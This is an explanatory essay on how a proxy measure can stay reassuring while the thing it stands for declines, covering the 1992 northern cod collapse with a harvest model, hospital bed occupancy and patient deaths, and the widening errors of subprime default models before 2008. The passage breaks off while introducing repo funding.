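In January 1989 federal scientists announced that the stock was about two-thirds of the size they had estimated in 1987. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a page from an ocean research programme, warns against reading this as a collapse in the 1980s. The estimate fell a great deal partly because scientists had re-evaluated the survey data, so its fall doesn't show that the stock itself had shrunk as much.

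The scientists said the quota would have to fall to 125,000 tonnes to keep to the target share. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000, partly to limit job losses. When Harris's panel called in 1990 for an immediate reduction in fishing, the government accepted most of its recommendations but declined to cut that year's quota further. From 1989 on, bad measurement no longer fully explained the overfishing, because the government allowed almost twice the recommended catch even after the proxy gap had narrowed.

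The quota was 190,000 tonnes in 1991, but boats landed only about 150,000. In February 1992 the government cut the limit for that year to 120,000 tonnes, which in effect shut the offshore fishery and affected as many as 8,000 jobs. By summer, scientists put the spawning stock at between 50,000 and 110,000 tonnes, about a tenth of its long-term average and down from an estimate of about 400,000 four years earlier.

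On 2 July 1992 the minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year moratorium. The Government of Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992) describes initial payments of $225 a week for fishermen and plant workers who had no other support. The initial estimate was that 9,000 fishermen and 10,000 plant workers would lose their work. This was too low, according to Schrank and Roy's *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (2013). According to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Major Milestones*, about 28,000 people were eligible for income support, and a later programme for workers across the Atlantic groundfish industry cost $1.9 billion. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* puts the number of affected workers at about 40,000, nearly 30,000 of them in Newfoundland and Labrador, and describes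 the closure as the largest layoff in Canadian history. The province's population fell by 10% in the following decade.

These job losses were more sudden than the fall in the catch, because a government can close a fishery in a day. Jobs on boats and in fish plants depended on the catch, not directly on how many fish remained in the sea, so few were lost to the shrinking stock while the nets still came up full. A quota of 125,000 tonnes in 1989 would have caused some of the losses three years earlier, but might have prevented some of the others.

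### Carrying capacity and the largest sustainable harvest

A standard model of a fished population helps to explain how a stock can support large catches for years and then fail:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

Here N is the size of the stock, H is the yearly harvest, and r is the rate at which a small stock grows when it has plenty of food and space. K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the sea can sustain, which is where an unfished stock would settle.

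Suppose K is 1,000 and r is 0.4. A stock of 1,000 adds nothing, because the fish already use all the available food and space. A stock of 100 adds only 36 units a year, because there are few fish to breed. Growth is highest at a stock of 500, which adds 100 units a year, so the largest sustainable harvest is 100 units a year, or rK/4 in general. This harvest is a yearly flow that depends on both r and K, while carrying capacity is an amount of fish.

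| Yearly harvest | Stable stock | Level below which the stock collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | none |
| 80 | 724 | 276 |
| 99 | 550 | 450 |
| 100 | 500, but any loss starts a collapse | 500 |
| Above 100 | none | any stock collapses |

The first 80 units of harvest lower the stable stock by 276, and the next 19 lower it by another 174. At a harvest of 100, the two levels in the table meet. This is the tipping point, because any larger harvest exceeds growth whatever the size of the stock. Near the tipping point, the stock also recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which some ecologists use as an early warning.

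The stock then declines slowly at first. If the harvest is 110 and the stock starts at 550, the fish last for about 25 years. The first 150 units take nearly 14 years to disappear and the last 200 take less than three, because the same catch removes a growing share of a stock that is replacing itself less and less. Going back to the old harvest of 99 doesn't stop the decline if it comes too late. A stock of 550 could have supported that harvest indefinitely, but a stock of 400 grows by only 96 units a year, so it keeps shrinking.

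The stock acts as a buffer, like the soil around an acidified lake, but how fast it recovers depends on how much of it is left. Removing fish speeds up the recovery until the stock falls to 500, after which removing more slows it down.

The obvious weakness of this model is that boats go on catching the same amount however few fish there are. If a fleet of fixed size instead has a catch proportional to the stock (b = 1), the tipping point goes away. More fishing then means a smaller stock, and the stock shrinks smoothly towards zero as the fleet grows. With hyperstable catches, the tipping point comes back. For b between 0 and 1 the stable state disappears when fishing has pushed the stock down to

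N = K × (1 − b)/(2 − b)

which is about 412 when b is 0.3. Hyperstability can therefore do two kinds of damage. It hides the decline from managers, and it lets the fleet keep making large catches from a stock that can no longer replace them.

The northern cod were probably never as productive as the fish in this example. Rose and colleagues cite simulations that suggest a historic stock of 2.5 to 3.5 million tonnes, and they think that fishing could sustainably take about 10% of the stock each year. That fits the traditional catches of 150,000 to 300,000 tonnes. Catches in the 1960s were far above that range. In most years of the 1980s they were back within it, at 230,000 to 270,000 tonnes, but the stock was much smaller by then.

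Natural changes can also move the tipping point. If colder water or a shortage of food lowers K from 1,000 to 800, the largest sustainable harvest drops from 100 to 80. A harvest of 90, which used to leave a stable stock of about 658, now leads to collapse, even though the catch has not increased.

### How sudden was the decline itself?

If the cod declined gradually through the 1980s while catch rates held up, the case is a good example of a steadily widening gap that ended in sudden harm. But if most of them died or moved away within a few years, the gap would have widened abruptly, and the sudden harm would need much less explanation.

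Hutchings concludes that excessive fishing was the only significant cause of the collapse. The slow change in the survey tows and the inshore catch rates that Hutchings and Ferguson collected both suggest that the decline was gradual. Hutchings and Ferguson add that unreported inshore catches may have tripled between the early 1980s and the end of the decade, which would have increased fishing pressure without appearing in the statistics.

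The discarding of young fish fits the same account. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) studied six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993. They found no drop in the number of young fish, although a popular explanation for the collapses was that too few young cod had been entering the fishery. Their test would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%. They also found that young fish died at higher rates where adults did, as one would expect if boats that fished harder also threw more small fish overboard. Discarding of this kind grows with fishing, so it needn't make the decline abrupt. It also distorts another proxy, because discarded fish are missing from the catch records that scientists use to reconstruct the stock.

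Other evidence suggests that the collapse had natural causes, including cold water and the loss of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) reports that the spawning stock recovered through the 1980s and then fell rapidly to its lowest point in 1995. Capelin collapsed in 1991. In the same assessment, the natural death rate of cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. These are continuous rates, so with no fishing, about 67% of the fish would survive a year at 0.4 and about 8% at 2.5.

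If those figures are right, the decline itself was very abrupt. Other evidence also suggests a change in the sea. Memorial University's *Shifting environmental conditions contribute to northern cod collapse and recovery* (2025) reports that the collapse came in one of the coldest periods of the past century, and that several bottom-dwelling species that no fleet was targeting collapsed at the same time. Boats may have caught some of those fish by accident, but the cod quota is hard to blame for their decline.

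However, natural deaths peaked largely at or after the closure, so they explain the continued fall after July 1992 better than the decline before it. A model can also count unreported catches as natural deaths. The federal model makes some allowance for this, and Winters and Brattey report that it would take an unrealistic amount of unreported catch to explain the fall in the surveys. Federal scientists acknowledge that they don't fully understand what caused the large changes in natural deaths. In 1992 the minister blamed "primarily" ecological factors, though the scientific summary issued with the announcement named no single main cause. The minister had allowed more fishing than scientists advised, and so had an obvious interest in that explanation.

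Rose and colleagues argue that many cod really did move south in the early 1990s. Hutchings thinks that boats simply emptied the northern grounds first. The two accounts predict different things, and Rose and colleagues checked several of them:

- Cod became scarce in some northern areas where nobody was fishing.
- Densities in the south rose to four times their level in the 1980s.
- Cod caught in the south had more vertebrae than southern cod usually have, and produced as much natural antifreeze as northern fish.

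Local overfishing alone seems unlikely to have produced the second and third findings. A southward shift of the cod would have been sudden, and it would have immediately made the proxy less reliable by bringing more fish to the grounds where the fleets were working. It would also have sped up the real decline by making the remaining cod easier to catch. But moving doesn't kill fish, so heavy fishing or some other cause of death is still needed to explain the collapse. Rose and colleagues themselves say that decades of overfishing were a major cause.

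It seems most likely that heavy fishing left the stock small and concentrated, and that worsening conditions then made it decline much faster in the early 1990s. In the harvest model, steady overfishing can end in a sudden fall. Even so, the number of missing fish almost certainly did not grow at a steady rate, which makes the northern cod a weaker example of steady drift and sudden harm than the usual story suggests. It is a better example of how a proxy can stay high while the thing it stands for declines.

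### The stock since the moratorium

Crosbie hoped that inshore fishing would resume in the spring of 1994. Limited inshore fishing continued in most years, but the moratorium lasted until 2024. In the harvest model, a stock of 100 recovers to 800 in about nine years if fishing stops. The real cod took much longer, even though fishing killed less than 5% of the older fish each year from 2004 onwards. Natural mortality averaged 0.47 from 1995 on, enough to kill more than a third of those fish every year, and capelin have still not returned to their earlier numbers. A model with a fixed r and K leaves out these changes.

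The spawning stock grew substantially between 2010 and 2016 and then levelled off. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) estimated it at 524,000 tonnes and reported limited prospects for growth even with no fishing. In June 2025, the Government of Canada's *Contributing to a stronger economy for Newfoundland and Labrador* (2025) announced a larger quota on the grounds that the stock had been stable since 2017 and was bigger than the previous assessment had indicated. The 2026 assessment estimates the stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70% probability that it is in the "Healthy Zone". The Government of Canada then raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (*Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026).

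The estimates remain unstable. The 2025 assessment put the 2022 spawning stock at 541,000 tonnes, and the 2026 assessment lowered that figure to 284,000. Between the two assessments, scientists dropped the recent data from tagged fish. Fishermen had been returning fewer tags than expected, which made it look as if they were catching a smaller share of the stock, and nobody yet knows why the returns fell.

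The boundary of the healthy zone can also move. It is set at 80% of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable harvest, and scientists have repeatedly lowered their estimate of that stock. Fisheries and Oceans Canada cautions that the cod's official status has therefore tended to improve more than the amount of fish in the water justifies.

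## Hospital bed occupancy and patient deaths

Bed occupancy is the share of a hospital's available beds that have patients in them. It is a common measure of efficiency because an empty bed ties up money, space and often staff. Madsen, Ladelund and Linneberg (2014) note in *High Levels Of Bed Occupancy* that people have long taken high occupancy as a sign of a productive hospital. But a hospital needs spare beds for the days when more people than usual fall ill. It can't know in advance which days those will be, so it has to keep spare beds on quiet days too, when 20 empty beds out of 100 look like waste.

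Bed occupancy has risen gradually in several countries. In England it rose from 87.7% in late 2010 to 92% in late 2019, according to *A compartmental model to describe acute medical in-patient flow through a hospital*. *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage* (2025) reports that US occupancy averaged 63.9% from 2009 to 2019 and 75.3% in the year after the COVID-19 emergency ended, when hospitals had fewer staffed beds.

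The proxy gap here is the number of hours the next patient will wait for care. Occupancy doesn't measure that wait, so someone who judged hospitals by occupancy alone would see these changes as gains in efficiency.

### Queueing delay

The simplest model of a queue has one bed. Patients arrive at random, on average λ a day, and need the bed for an average time T. Lengths of stay vary so that a patient already in the bed will, on average, need it for another T.

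Suppose a new patient finds L others in the system, on average. Each of them will use the bed for T, and then the new patient will too, so the total time in the system is

W = T × (L + 1)

The average number of patients in the system equals the arrival rate times the time each one spends there, so L = λW. Putting this into the first equation gives

W = T/(1 − ρ), with ρ = λT

where ρ is the utilisation, the share of the time that the bed is in use. At 80% utilisation, patients spend 5 times the length of a stay in the system, including the stay itself. At 90% they spend 10 times as long, and at 95% they spend 20 times as long. Each halving of the spare capacity doubles the time.

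The delay comes entirely from fluctuation. If patients arrived at exact intervals and all stayed equally long, the bed could be in use almost all the time and nobody would wait. Proudlove (2024), in *The 85% bed occupancy fallacy*, gives an approximate formula for the wait when n beds share one queue. With the same random arrivals and stays, it is

wait ≈ T × ρ^(√(2(n + 1)) − 1) / (n(1 − ρ))

The table applies it to patients who stay five days on average.

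| Occupancy | Wait with 1 bed | Wait with 20 beds | Wait with 100 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 days | 9 hours | 20 minutes |
| 85% | 28 days | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 45 days | 34 hours | 3 hours |
| 95% | 95 days | 91 hours | 12 hours |

With more beds, one patient's long stay matters less because another bed will probably come free soon. A large hospital can therefore run fuller before delays become noticeable, but the delays then grow faster. As occupancy rises from 80% to 95%, the wait grows about fivefold with one bed and almost fortyfold with 100. If a pool of 100 beds had followed England's rise from 87.7% to 92%, the average wait would have gone from 1.7 hours to 5. So a slow, steady rise in occupancy can make the proxy gap widen faster and faster.

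These curves bend upwards smoothly, with no point at which trouble suddenly begins. They also describe delay, which doesn't always do a patient much harm.

### The 85% rule

Many health organisations treat 85% occupancy as the limit for safe care. Gooroo's *Time to stop talking about bed occupancy*, a blog post from a planning-software company, traces the figure to a single spreadsheet simulation of 200 hypothetical beds, which Bagust, Place and Posnett published in the *British Medical Journal* in 1999. They simulated emergency patients arriving at random and counted how often a patient who needed a bed at once would find none, but they didn't simulate deaths. The risk of finding no bed became noticeable when average occupancy exceeded about 85%, and at 90% or more the hospital could expect regular shortages and occasional crises.

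Official limits on bed occupancy vary. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* gives 85% as the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's limit and 92% as NHS England's. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* reports that Sweden's guidelines set 85% for unplanned care and 95% for planned care. The higher limit for planned care makes sense in queueing terms because planned admissions fluctuate less.

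Proudlove argues that occupancy shouldn't be a target. A hospital should first decide how often it can accept having no free bed, and the right occupancy depends on that limit and on how much demand varies. In a simple model of a children's unit in Greater Manchester, 34 beds are 54% full on average, and all of them are in use about 0.1% of the time. Cutting the unit to 22 beds would bring it to the supposedly ideal 85%, but a child would find every bed taken 34% of the time.

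Larger simulations also suggest that 85% is too high for most wards. In *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, Pratt and Wood (2021) used lengths of stay from across England to work out how full a ward can be, on average, without running out of beds too often. The answer was 45–79% for a 15-bed ward and 64–84% for a 50-bed ward. It also depended on the specialty and on how many days of shortage a hospital will accept. A 25-bed gynaecology ward could average 57–58% if the hospital accepts a shortage on 2% of days, and 62–63% if it accepts one on 5%.

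Data from real hospitals don't all fit this pattern. Riahi, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Hospital Bed Occupancy on Patient Flow*, studied 25 public hospitals in Queensland, Australia, and looked for "choke points", where patients begin to arrive faster than they leave. They found them at about 117% occupancy in small hospitals, 91% in medium ones and 86% in large ones, so the small hospitals coped best. (Occupancy could exceed 100% because they divided by the number of beds each hospital had reported on one day of the year.)

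This is the reverse of what queueing theory predicts, but Riahi and colleagues picked the choke points by eye from graphs. Occupancy also follows a daily cycle. Morning admissions outpace discharges and push it to around 87%, and afternoon discharges bring it down. Some of the difference between arrivals and departures at high occupancy may therefore reflect the time of day. Riahi and colleagues also found that time in the emergency department rose by about 19 minutes for every ten-point increase in occupancy, but they fitted a straight line, which would not reveal a threshold.

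Keegan (2010), in *Hospital bed occupancy*, still defends the 85% rule as a useful starting point for planning Australian hospitals until better measures exist. The rule also remains influential in the United States, where a lead investigator quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *National hospital occupancy could hit 'dangerous' 85% threshold by 2032, researchers warn* expects tens to hundreds of thousands of extra deaths a year at that level. This tenfold range suggests that nobody knows well how deaths rise with occupancy, and a national average is a poor guide to how often any particular ward is full.

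### Deaths in German hospitals

*Stress on the Ward* (2013) provides the best-known evidence for an occupancy threshold above which deaths rise. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes expected a threshold because hospitals have several buffers against a surge in demand. Besides using its spare beds, a hospital can pay for overtime, hire temporary staff and cancel planned operations. Doctors and nurses can work harder and put the sickest patients first. These measures can keep patients safe even on a very busy ward, but once they run out, staff start giving seriously ill patients less thorough care, and stress leads to more mistakes.

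Most of these buffers recover within days once demand falls, unlike the soil around an acidified lake. Kuntz and colleagues call the point where the buffers run out a "safety tipping point", but it is a threshold in the terms used here, because their argument does not require a second stable state.

The researchers studied 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Each patient had one of six dangerous conditions: heart attack, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia, bleeding in the gut or a broken hip that needed replacing. For each day of a patient's first week, the researchers used the highest midnight occupancy the patient had experienced in the department so far to estimate the chance of dying that day. They adjusted for age, other illnesses, the season, the day of the week and the department. Their model allowed the risk to rise along one straight line up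 to some level of occupancy and along another above it, and they looked for the level that fitted the data best.

That level was 92.5% (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%). Occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths below it, but the risk climbed steeply above it. Kuntz and colleagues attribute 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the sample, about 1.8%, to occupancy above the threshold. Only 17% of patients experienced such crowding, and among them it accounted for one death in seven.

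The result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw figures, 3.8% of the patients who experienced occupancy above 92.5% died in the first week, compared with about 5.5% of the others. This comparison is misleading because patients who survive longer have more chances to experience a crowded night. Kuntz and colleagues therefore account for how long each patient had been in hospital.

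The researchers also considered whether doctors discharge healthier patients early when beds are short, which would leave a sicker group behind and make crowding seem deadlier than it is. Using a model that allowed for this, they estimated the threshold at 92.4%. They had no daily staffing figures, so they couldn't tell how much of the effect came from having too few nurses.

Kuntz and colleagues' 92.5% threshold also isn't comparable with 85% or 92% of the beds on an official list. They had no reliable count of usable beds, so they treated the fullest midnight in each department's records as its capacity. Midnight counts also often miss the busiest part of the day, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Hospital bed squeeze is being miscounted and causing congestion*.

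### Smooth rises and missing effects

In England, deaths appear to rise more gradually with occupancy. *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality* (Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani, 2022) followed up to 150 hospital trusts from 2010 to 2018. A trust with occupancy five percentage points higher had about 1.1% more deaths overall and a 3.1% higher death rate after emergency surgery. Across occupancy bands, deaths were lower below 85% and higher above 90%, with no obvious jump.

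They found no clear link between occupancy and deaths from heart attack, stroke or hip fracture, though the German study included all three conditions. Deaths from stroke and hip fracture were higher only in the band above 95% occupancy, which is some evidence for a late, steep rise. The link with overall deaths came from differences between trusts. When occupancy rose within a trust, its overall death rate didn't measurably change, although deaths after surgery increased. Poor management could explain part of this pattern, because a badly run trust may have both fuller beds and more deaths.

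The English figures are yearly averages, which can hide a threshold. Suppose every ward becomes dangerous at exactly 92.5% occupancy, and its daily occupancy varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A ward that averages 80% would then exceed the threshold on 0.6% of days. That share rises to 7% at an average of 85%, 31% at 90%, and 69% at 95%. Deaths would rise smoothly with average occupancy even though the danger on each ward began abruptly. If national occupancy grew slowly, the number of dangerous days would also grow gradually, without a sudden jump in any one year.

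It is hard to locate a threshold from other studies. Madsen and colleagues found that deaths were 9% higher at high occupancy than at low occupancy among 2.65 million Danish admissions, but comparing two groups can't show how deaths change between those levels. Riahi and colleagues cite a study of six Swedish hospitals that found no significant link between occupancy and deaths.

*The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* (Sharma, Moffa et al., 2022) analysed 1.15 million cases in 102 Swiss hospitals. Each extra day of high occupancy raised the odds of death by 2%. A day counted as "high" if it was among that hospital's busiest 15%, so the cut-off ranged from 42% to 96% occupancy. These cut-offs show how much hospitals differ, but they are not estimates of the occupancy at which deaths begin to rise.

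Studies of intensive care during the pandemic also gave mixed results. In *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland*, the share of patients alive after 40 days was about 81% whether intensive care was 50% or 70% full, and about 78% when it was 80% full. These percentages depend on which beds are counted, since 70% corresponded to about 85% of certified beds. The English study *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* reports a 31% higher risk of death for each 100% increase in occupancy relative to capacity before the pandemic. That estimate assumes that risk rises steadily with occupancy, so it isn't evidence against a threshold.

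Nearly all this evidence is observational. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality using systems-based factors* notes that nobody had run a prospective controlled study. Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani cite one English trust where deaths fell after it deliberately lowered its occupancy to about 90%, but the fall could have had other causes.

### Sharp threshold or steep curve

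The evidence for a steep rise in deaths at high occupancy is stronger than the evidence for a single threshold for all hospitals. Kuntz and colleagues showed convincingly that a line with a bend fits their sample better than a straight line. The best of the smoother curves they tried fitted slightly worse than the sharp bend. But the confidence interval for the bend is seven percentage points wide, and only about 13% of the patient-days lie above the bend. A curve that steepened quickly between 88% and 96% would be hard to distinguish from a sharp bend in these data. Individual wards may still have sharp thresholds, at different levels depending on their size, staff and patients.

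How hospitals should spend money depends on whether crowding does harm only above a threshold of 92.5% occupancy. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that adding 1% more beds with permanent staff would save about 22 lives a year in their sample, at 1.37 million euros per life. Adding the same beds but staffing them only on days above the threshold would save as many lives for 0.79 million euros each. The second figure assumes that crowding below the threshold does no harm. If deaths already rise at 88%, the cheaper plan leaves patients short of staff on days when more staff would help.

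Sharing patients between nearby hospitals is a good idea whether or not deaths jump at a threshold. If one hospital is 97% full and an equally large neighbour is 85% full, moving patients could bring both to 91%. This removes all of the danger if there is a threshold at 92.5%, and much of it if deaths follow a smooth but steep curve. The loss at one hospital would cancel the gain at the other only if deaths rose in a straight line. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that sharing would have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths in the German sample, before allowing for the risks and costs of moving patients.

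Planning for an average occupancy just below 92.5% would be unsafe even if there were a sharp threshold at that level. With the daily swings in the example above, a ward that averaged 92% would exceed the threshold on 46% of days.

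## Subprime mortgage scores before the 2007–2008 crisis

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone whom banks would once have turned down because of a poor credit history, undocumented income or too little money for a down payment. American lenders made about $2.5 trillion of these loans between 2001 and 2006, according to Gorton and Metrick's *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2009). Most lenders sold the loans through a process called securitisation, in which thousands of mortgages were pooled and investors bought bonds that paid out of the borrowers' repayments.

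The investors couldn't interview the borrowers, so they relied on a few numbers. The FICO credit score ranks people by how likely they are to miss a payment or go bankrupt within two years, based on their credit histories but not their income or assets. The loan-to-value ratio is the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Statistical models used such numbers to estimate the risk of default. That estimate was the proxy for the soundness of a loan, and the proxy gap is the true risk of default minus the estimate, in percentage points.

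### What the score left out

A loan officer can learn things a score doesn't capture, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information, because outsiders can't verify it. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that lenders stopped collecting this information once they were selling most of their loans.

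Suppose that one in ten applicants with a certain score is a bad risk, that lending to a bad risk loses 40 on average, and that a proper check costs 1 per applicant. A lender that keeps all its loans spends 1 to avoid an average loss of 4. A lender that sells 85% of its loans, without knowing in advance which ones, avoids an average loss of only 0.6, because investors bear the rest. The lender loses money on the check if it sells more than 75% of its loans.

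In Rajan and colleagues' more detailed model, lenders can behave this way even if investors understand what is happening and pay less for the loans. Each lender changes abruptly, but lenders do so at different times, so the market as a whole changes gradually. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

The interest rates on the loans fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates between borrowers in 1997 and about 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially a low one, as they would if lenders had stopped considering other information. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that interest rates became worse predictors of default.

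### The growing errors of default models

To measure the gap, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to 267,511 subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of such loans. The inputs included the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. Without refitting the model, they then compared its predictions with actual defaults in the first two years of nearly 2.6 million later loans. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the model's average error.

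| Year of loan | Predicted to default | Actually defaulted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

From 2001 to 2003 the actual default rate fell, so the loans seemed to be getting safer. But the predicted rate fell faster, and the gap between the two widened every year.

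Lenders' neglect may not explain all of this gap. The average credit score rose by 28 points between 2001 and 2004, but by the model's coefficients that would lower a prediction of 12% only to about 10%. Lower interest rates on the loans probably explain most of the remaining fall in the predictions. Interest rates were falling across the economy in those years, so the model may have wrongly treated lower rates as a sign of better borrowers.

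Comparing borrowers who provided few documents with those who provided more avoids much of this problem. Soft information matters more when a borrower has provided few documents, so its loss should produce larger errors for those loans. Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans and compared the errors. The two groups had similar errors in 2001 and 2002. The average error was then larger for loans with little documentation, by 1.0 percentage point in 2003, 1.7 in 2004, 4.7 in 2005 and 10.3 in 2006. The two kinds of loan were common in mostly the same areas, so local unemployment and house prices can't easily explain the difference, unless borrowers with few documents were also more vulnerable to a downturn. The researchers also predicted defaults on loans made in 1999 and 2000 with little documentation, before most of the growth in securitisation. Those errors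 were about one percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*. They adjusted the performance of each year's loans for differences in borrowers, loan terms and economic conditions, and found that quality had declined for six years in a row before the crisis. The Cleveland Fed's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009) states that new loans got worse every year between 2001 and 2007.

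It's less certain that securitisation was the reason. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016. Both standard models and machine-learning methods could be very inaccurate on loans from years outside their training data, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. They attribute the failures to changes in how a borrower's characteristics relate to later events, such as a fall in the value of the home. So a default model can fail without any neglect by lenders. But this general explanation doesn't obviously account for the larger errors on loans with little documentation.

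### How rising house prices hid the gap

Many subprime loans had a fixed interest rate for two or three years, after which the rate rose steeply. Gorton and Metrick explain that this essentially forced the borrower to refinance, which means taking out a new loan to pay off the old one. The borrower's ability to refinance depended on the price of the house.

Suppose someone buys a $200,000 house with a $174,000 loan, which is 87% of the house's value and about the average for 2006. If prices rise by 10% a year, the house is worth $242,000 after two years, and the debt is about 72% of its value. A borrower who can't afford the payments can refinance, or sell the house and repay everything. If the price instead falls by 15%, the house is worth $170,000, and selling it won't clear the debt.

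While house prices were rising, many loans to people who couldn't afford them were still repaid in full. Rising prices kept adding to home equity, the part of a house's value that its owner doesn't owe to a lender, and this equity was a buffer against default. Rising prices also made the data for the next default model misleading, since a loan that a struggling borrower paid off by refinancing would count as a success. Almost half of the $2.5 trillion in subprime loans was issued in 2005 and 2006, and Gorton and Metrick think that much of this was probably refinancing of earlier loans.

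*Relaxed Credit Standards in the U.S. Housing Boom* describes how the boom ended. Interest rates on existing adjustable-rate loans rose from 2006, house prices fell, and subprime borrowers could no longer refinance. Foreclosures increased, and lenders lost money because the homes were worth less than the debts.

### Bad loans or falling prices?

The Cleveland Fed calls it a myth that falling house prices caused the crisis, and says they "only revealed the problems with subprime mortgages". The opposite view is that the fall in prices did cause the crisis, and that the same loans would have been fine without it.

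Rajan and colleagues tested this by giving their model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. They again refitted the model each year. For loans from 2001 to 2004, the errors barely changed. For 2005 loans, the average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points, and for 2006 loans it fell from 15.1 to 6.1. House prices therefore account for about 40% of the error in 2005 and 60% in 2006. They account for even more of the increase in error between those years, which shrank from 6.8 points to 1.2 when the model included them.

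This is fairly good evidence that loan quality declined gradually and that the harm was sudden mostly because of house prices. However, the adjustment for house prices may be too small. The model's estimate of their effect comes mostly from years in which they rose, and a fall that leaves people owing more than their home is worth may do much more damage than an equal rise prevents. If so, some of the remaining error is also due to prices.

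Bad loans and falling prices can also make each other worse. These default rates are invented, but they show how:

| | Prices rise | Prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sound loans | 5% | 10% |
| Weak loans | 10% | 35% |

If weak lending alone added 5 percentage points to the default rate, a fall in house prices alone added 5, and the two together added 30, the other 20 points could not be attributed to either one alone, because avoiding either would have prevented them. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that such an interaction may explain part of their errors, and that they didn't model it. If something like this happened, the Cleveland Fed is wrong that falling prices merely revealed the problem, since they also turned many weak loans into defaults.

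The gap grew slowly if one defines a loan's true risk by assuming that house prices would keep rising. If one instead uses the prices that actually followed, the gap jumped for loans made in 2005 and 2006.

Researchers also disagree about how far lending standards fell. *Relaxed Credit Standards in the U.S. Housing Boom* lists nine papers that found that looser standards contributed to the crisis, but the Cleveland Fed calls it a myth that declining standards triggered it. The reported characteristics of the loans don't suggest a sudden collapse. In Rajan and colleagues' data, the average loan-to-value ratio rose only from 84.6% in 2001 to 87% in 2006, and the average credit score rose from 611 to 636. The share of loans with little documentation rose from 26% to 44%, but it hardly changed between 2005 and 2006. A lender could meet the same standards on paper while approving worse borrowers,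 as the theory about soft information predicts. Many investors may also have understood the loans well enough but misjudged house prices. Rajan and colleagues cite research in which analysts' reports treated a fall in prices as very unlikely.

### Thin bank capital

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners rather than from lenders or depositors. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 96 of debt and 4 of capital. If the assets fall in value by 3, the owners lose most of their money, but the bank can still repay everyone else. If the assets fall by 5, they are worth 95, and the bank can't repay the 96 it owes.

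Suppose the bank's assets are all mortgages, interest income covers the defaults it expected, and each default costs half the loan. A proxy gap of 6 percentage points between expected and actual defaults then causes a loss of 3% of assets, and a gap of 10 points causes a loss of 5%. The bank fails at a gap of 8 points, about the size of the error that Rajan and colleagues found for loans made in 2004. No large bank held only subprime mortgages, so this example exaggerates a typical bank's exposure. But it shows how little extra default risk a bank's capital can absorb if the bank holds a lot of these loans.

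Capital is a buffer, like the soil around an acidified lake, but a bank can get into trouble well before its capital runs out. After losing 3, the bank has assets of 97 and capital of 1. If it wants to bring capital back to 4% of assets and can't raise more, it has to shrink its assets to 25, which means selling nearly three-quarters of what it owns even though it is still solvent.

Mortgage bonds had a similar buffer. Each pool of loans backed several layers of bonds, and the lowest layers took the first losses. If those layers made up 20% of a pool, the top layer lost nothing until losses exceeded 20%. Pools whose loans were riskier than their scores suggested should have had a thicker buffer. For pools from 2005 and 2006, Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the thickness of the buffer and the error in their model's default predictions. The rating agencies judged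 the bonds with similar models, so the gap that caused the losses also made the buffer look adequate.

### A run by short-term lenders

Large American investment banks funded about half of their assets with repurchase agreements, or "repo". In a repo, a bank sells a bond and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan with the bond as collateral. If the bond is worth $100 and the lender pays $80, the 20% difference is the "haircut", which protects the lender if the bank fails.

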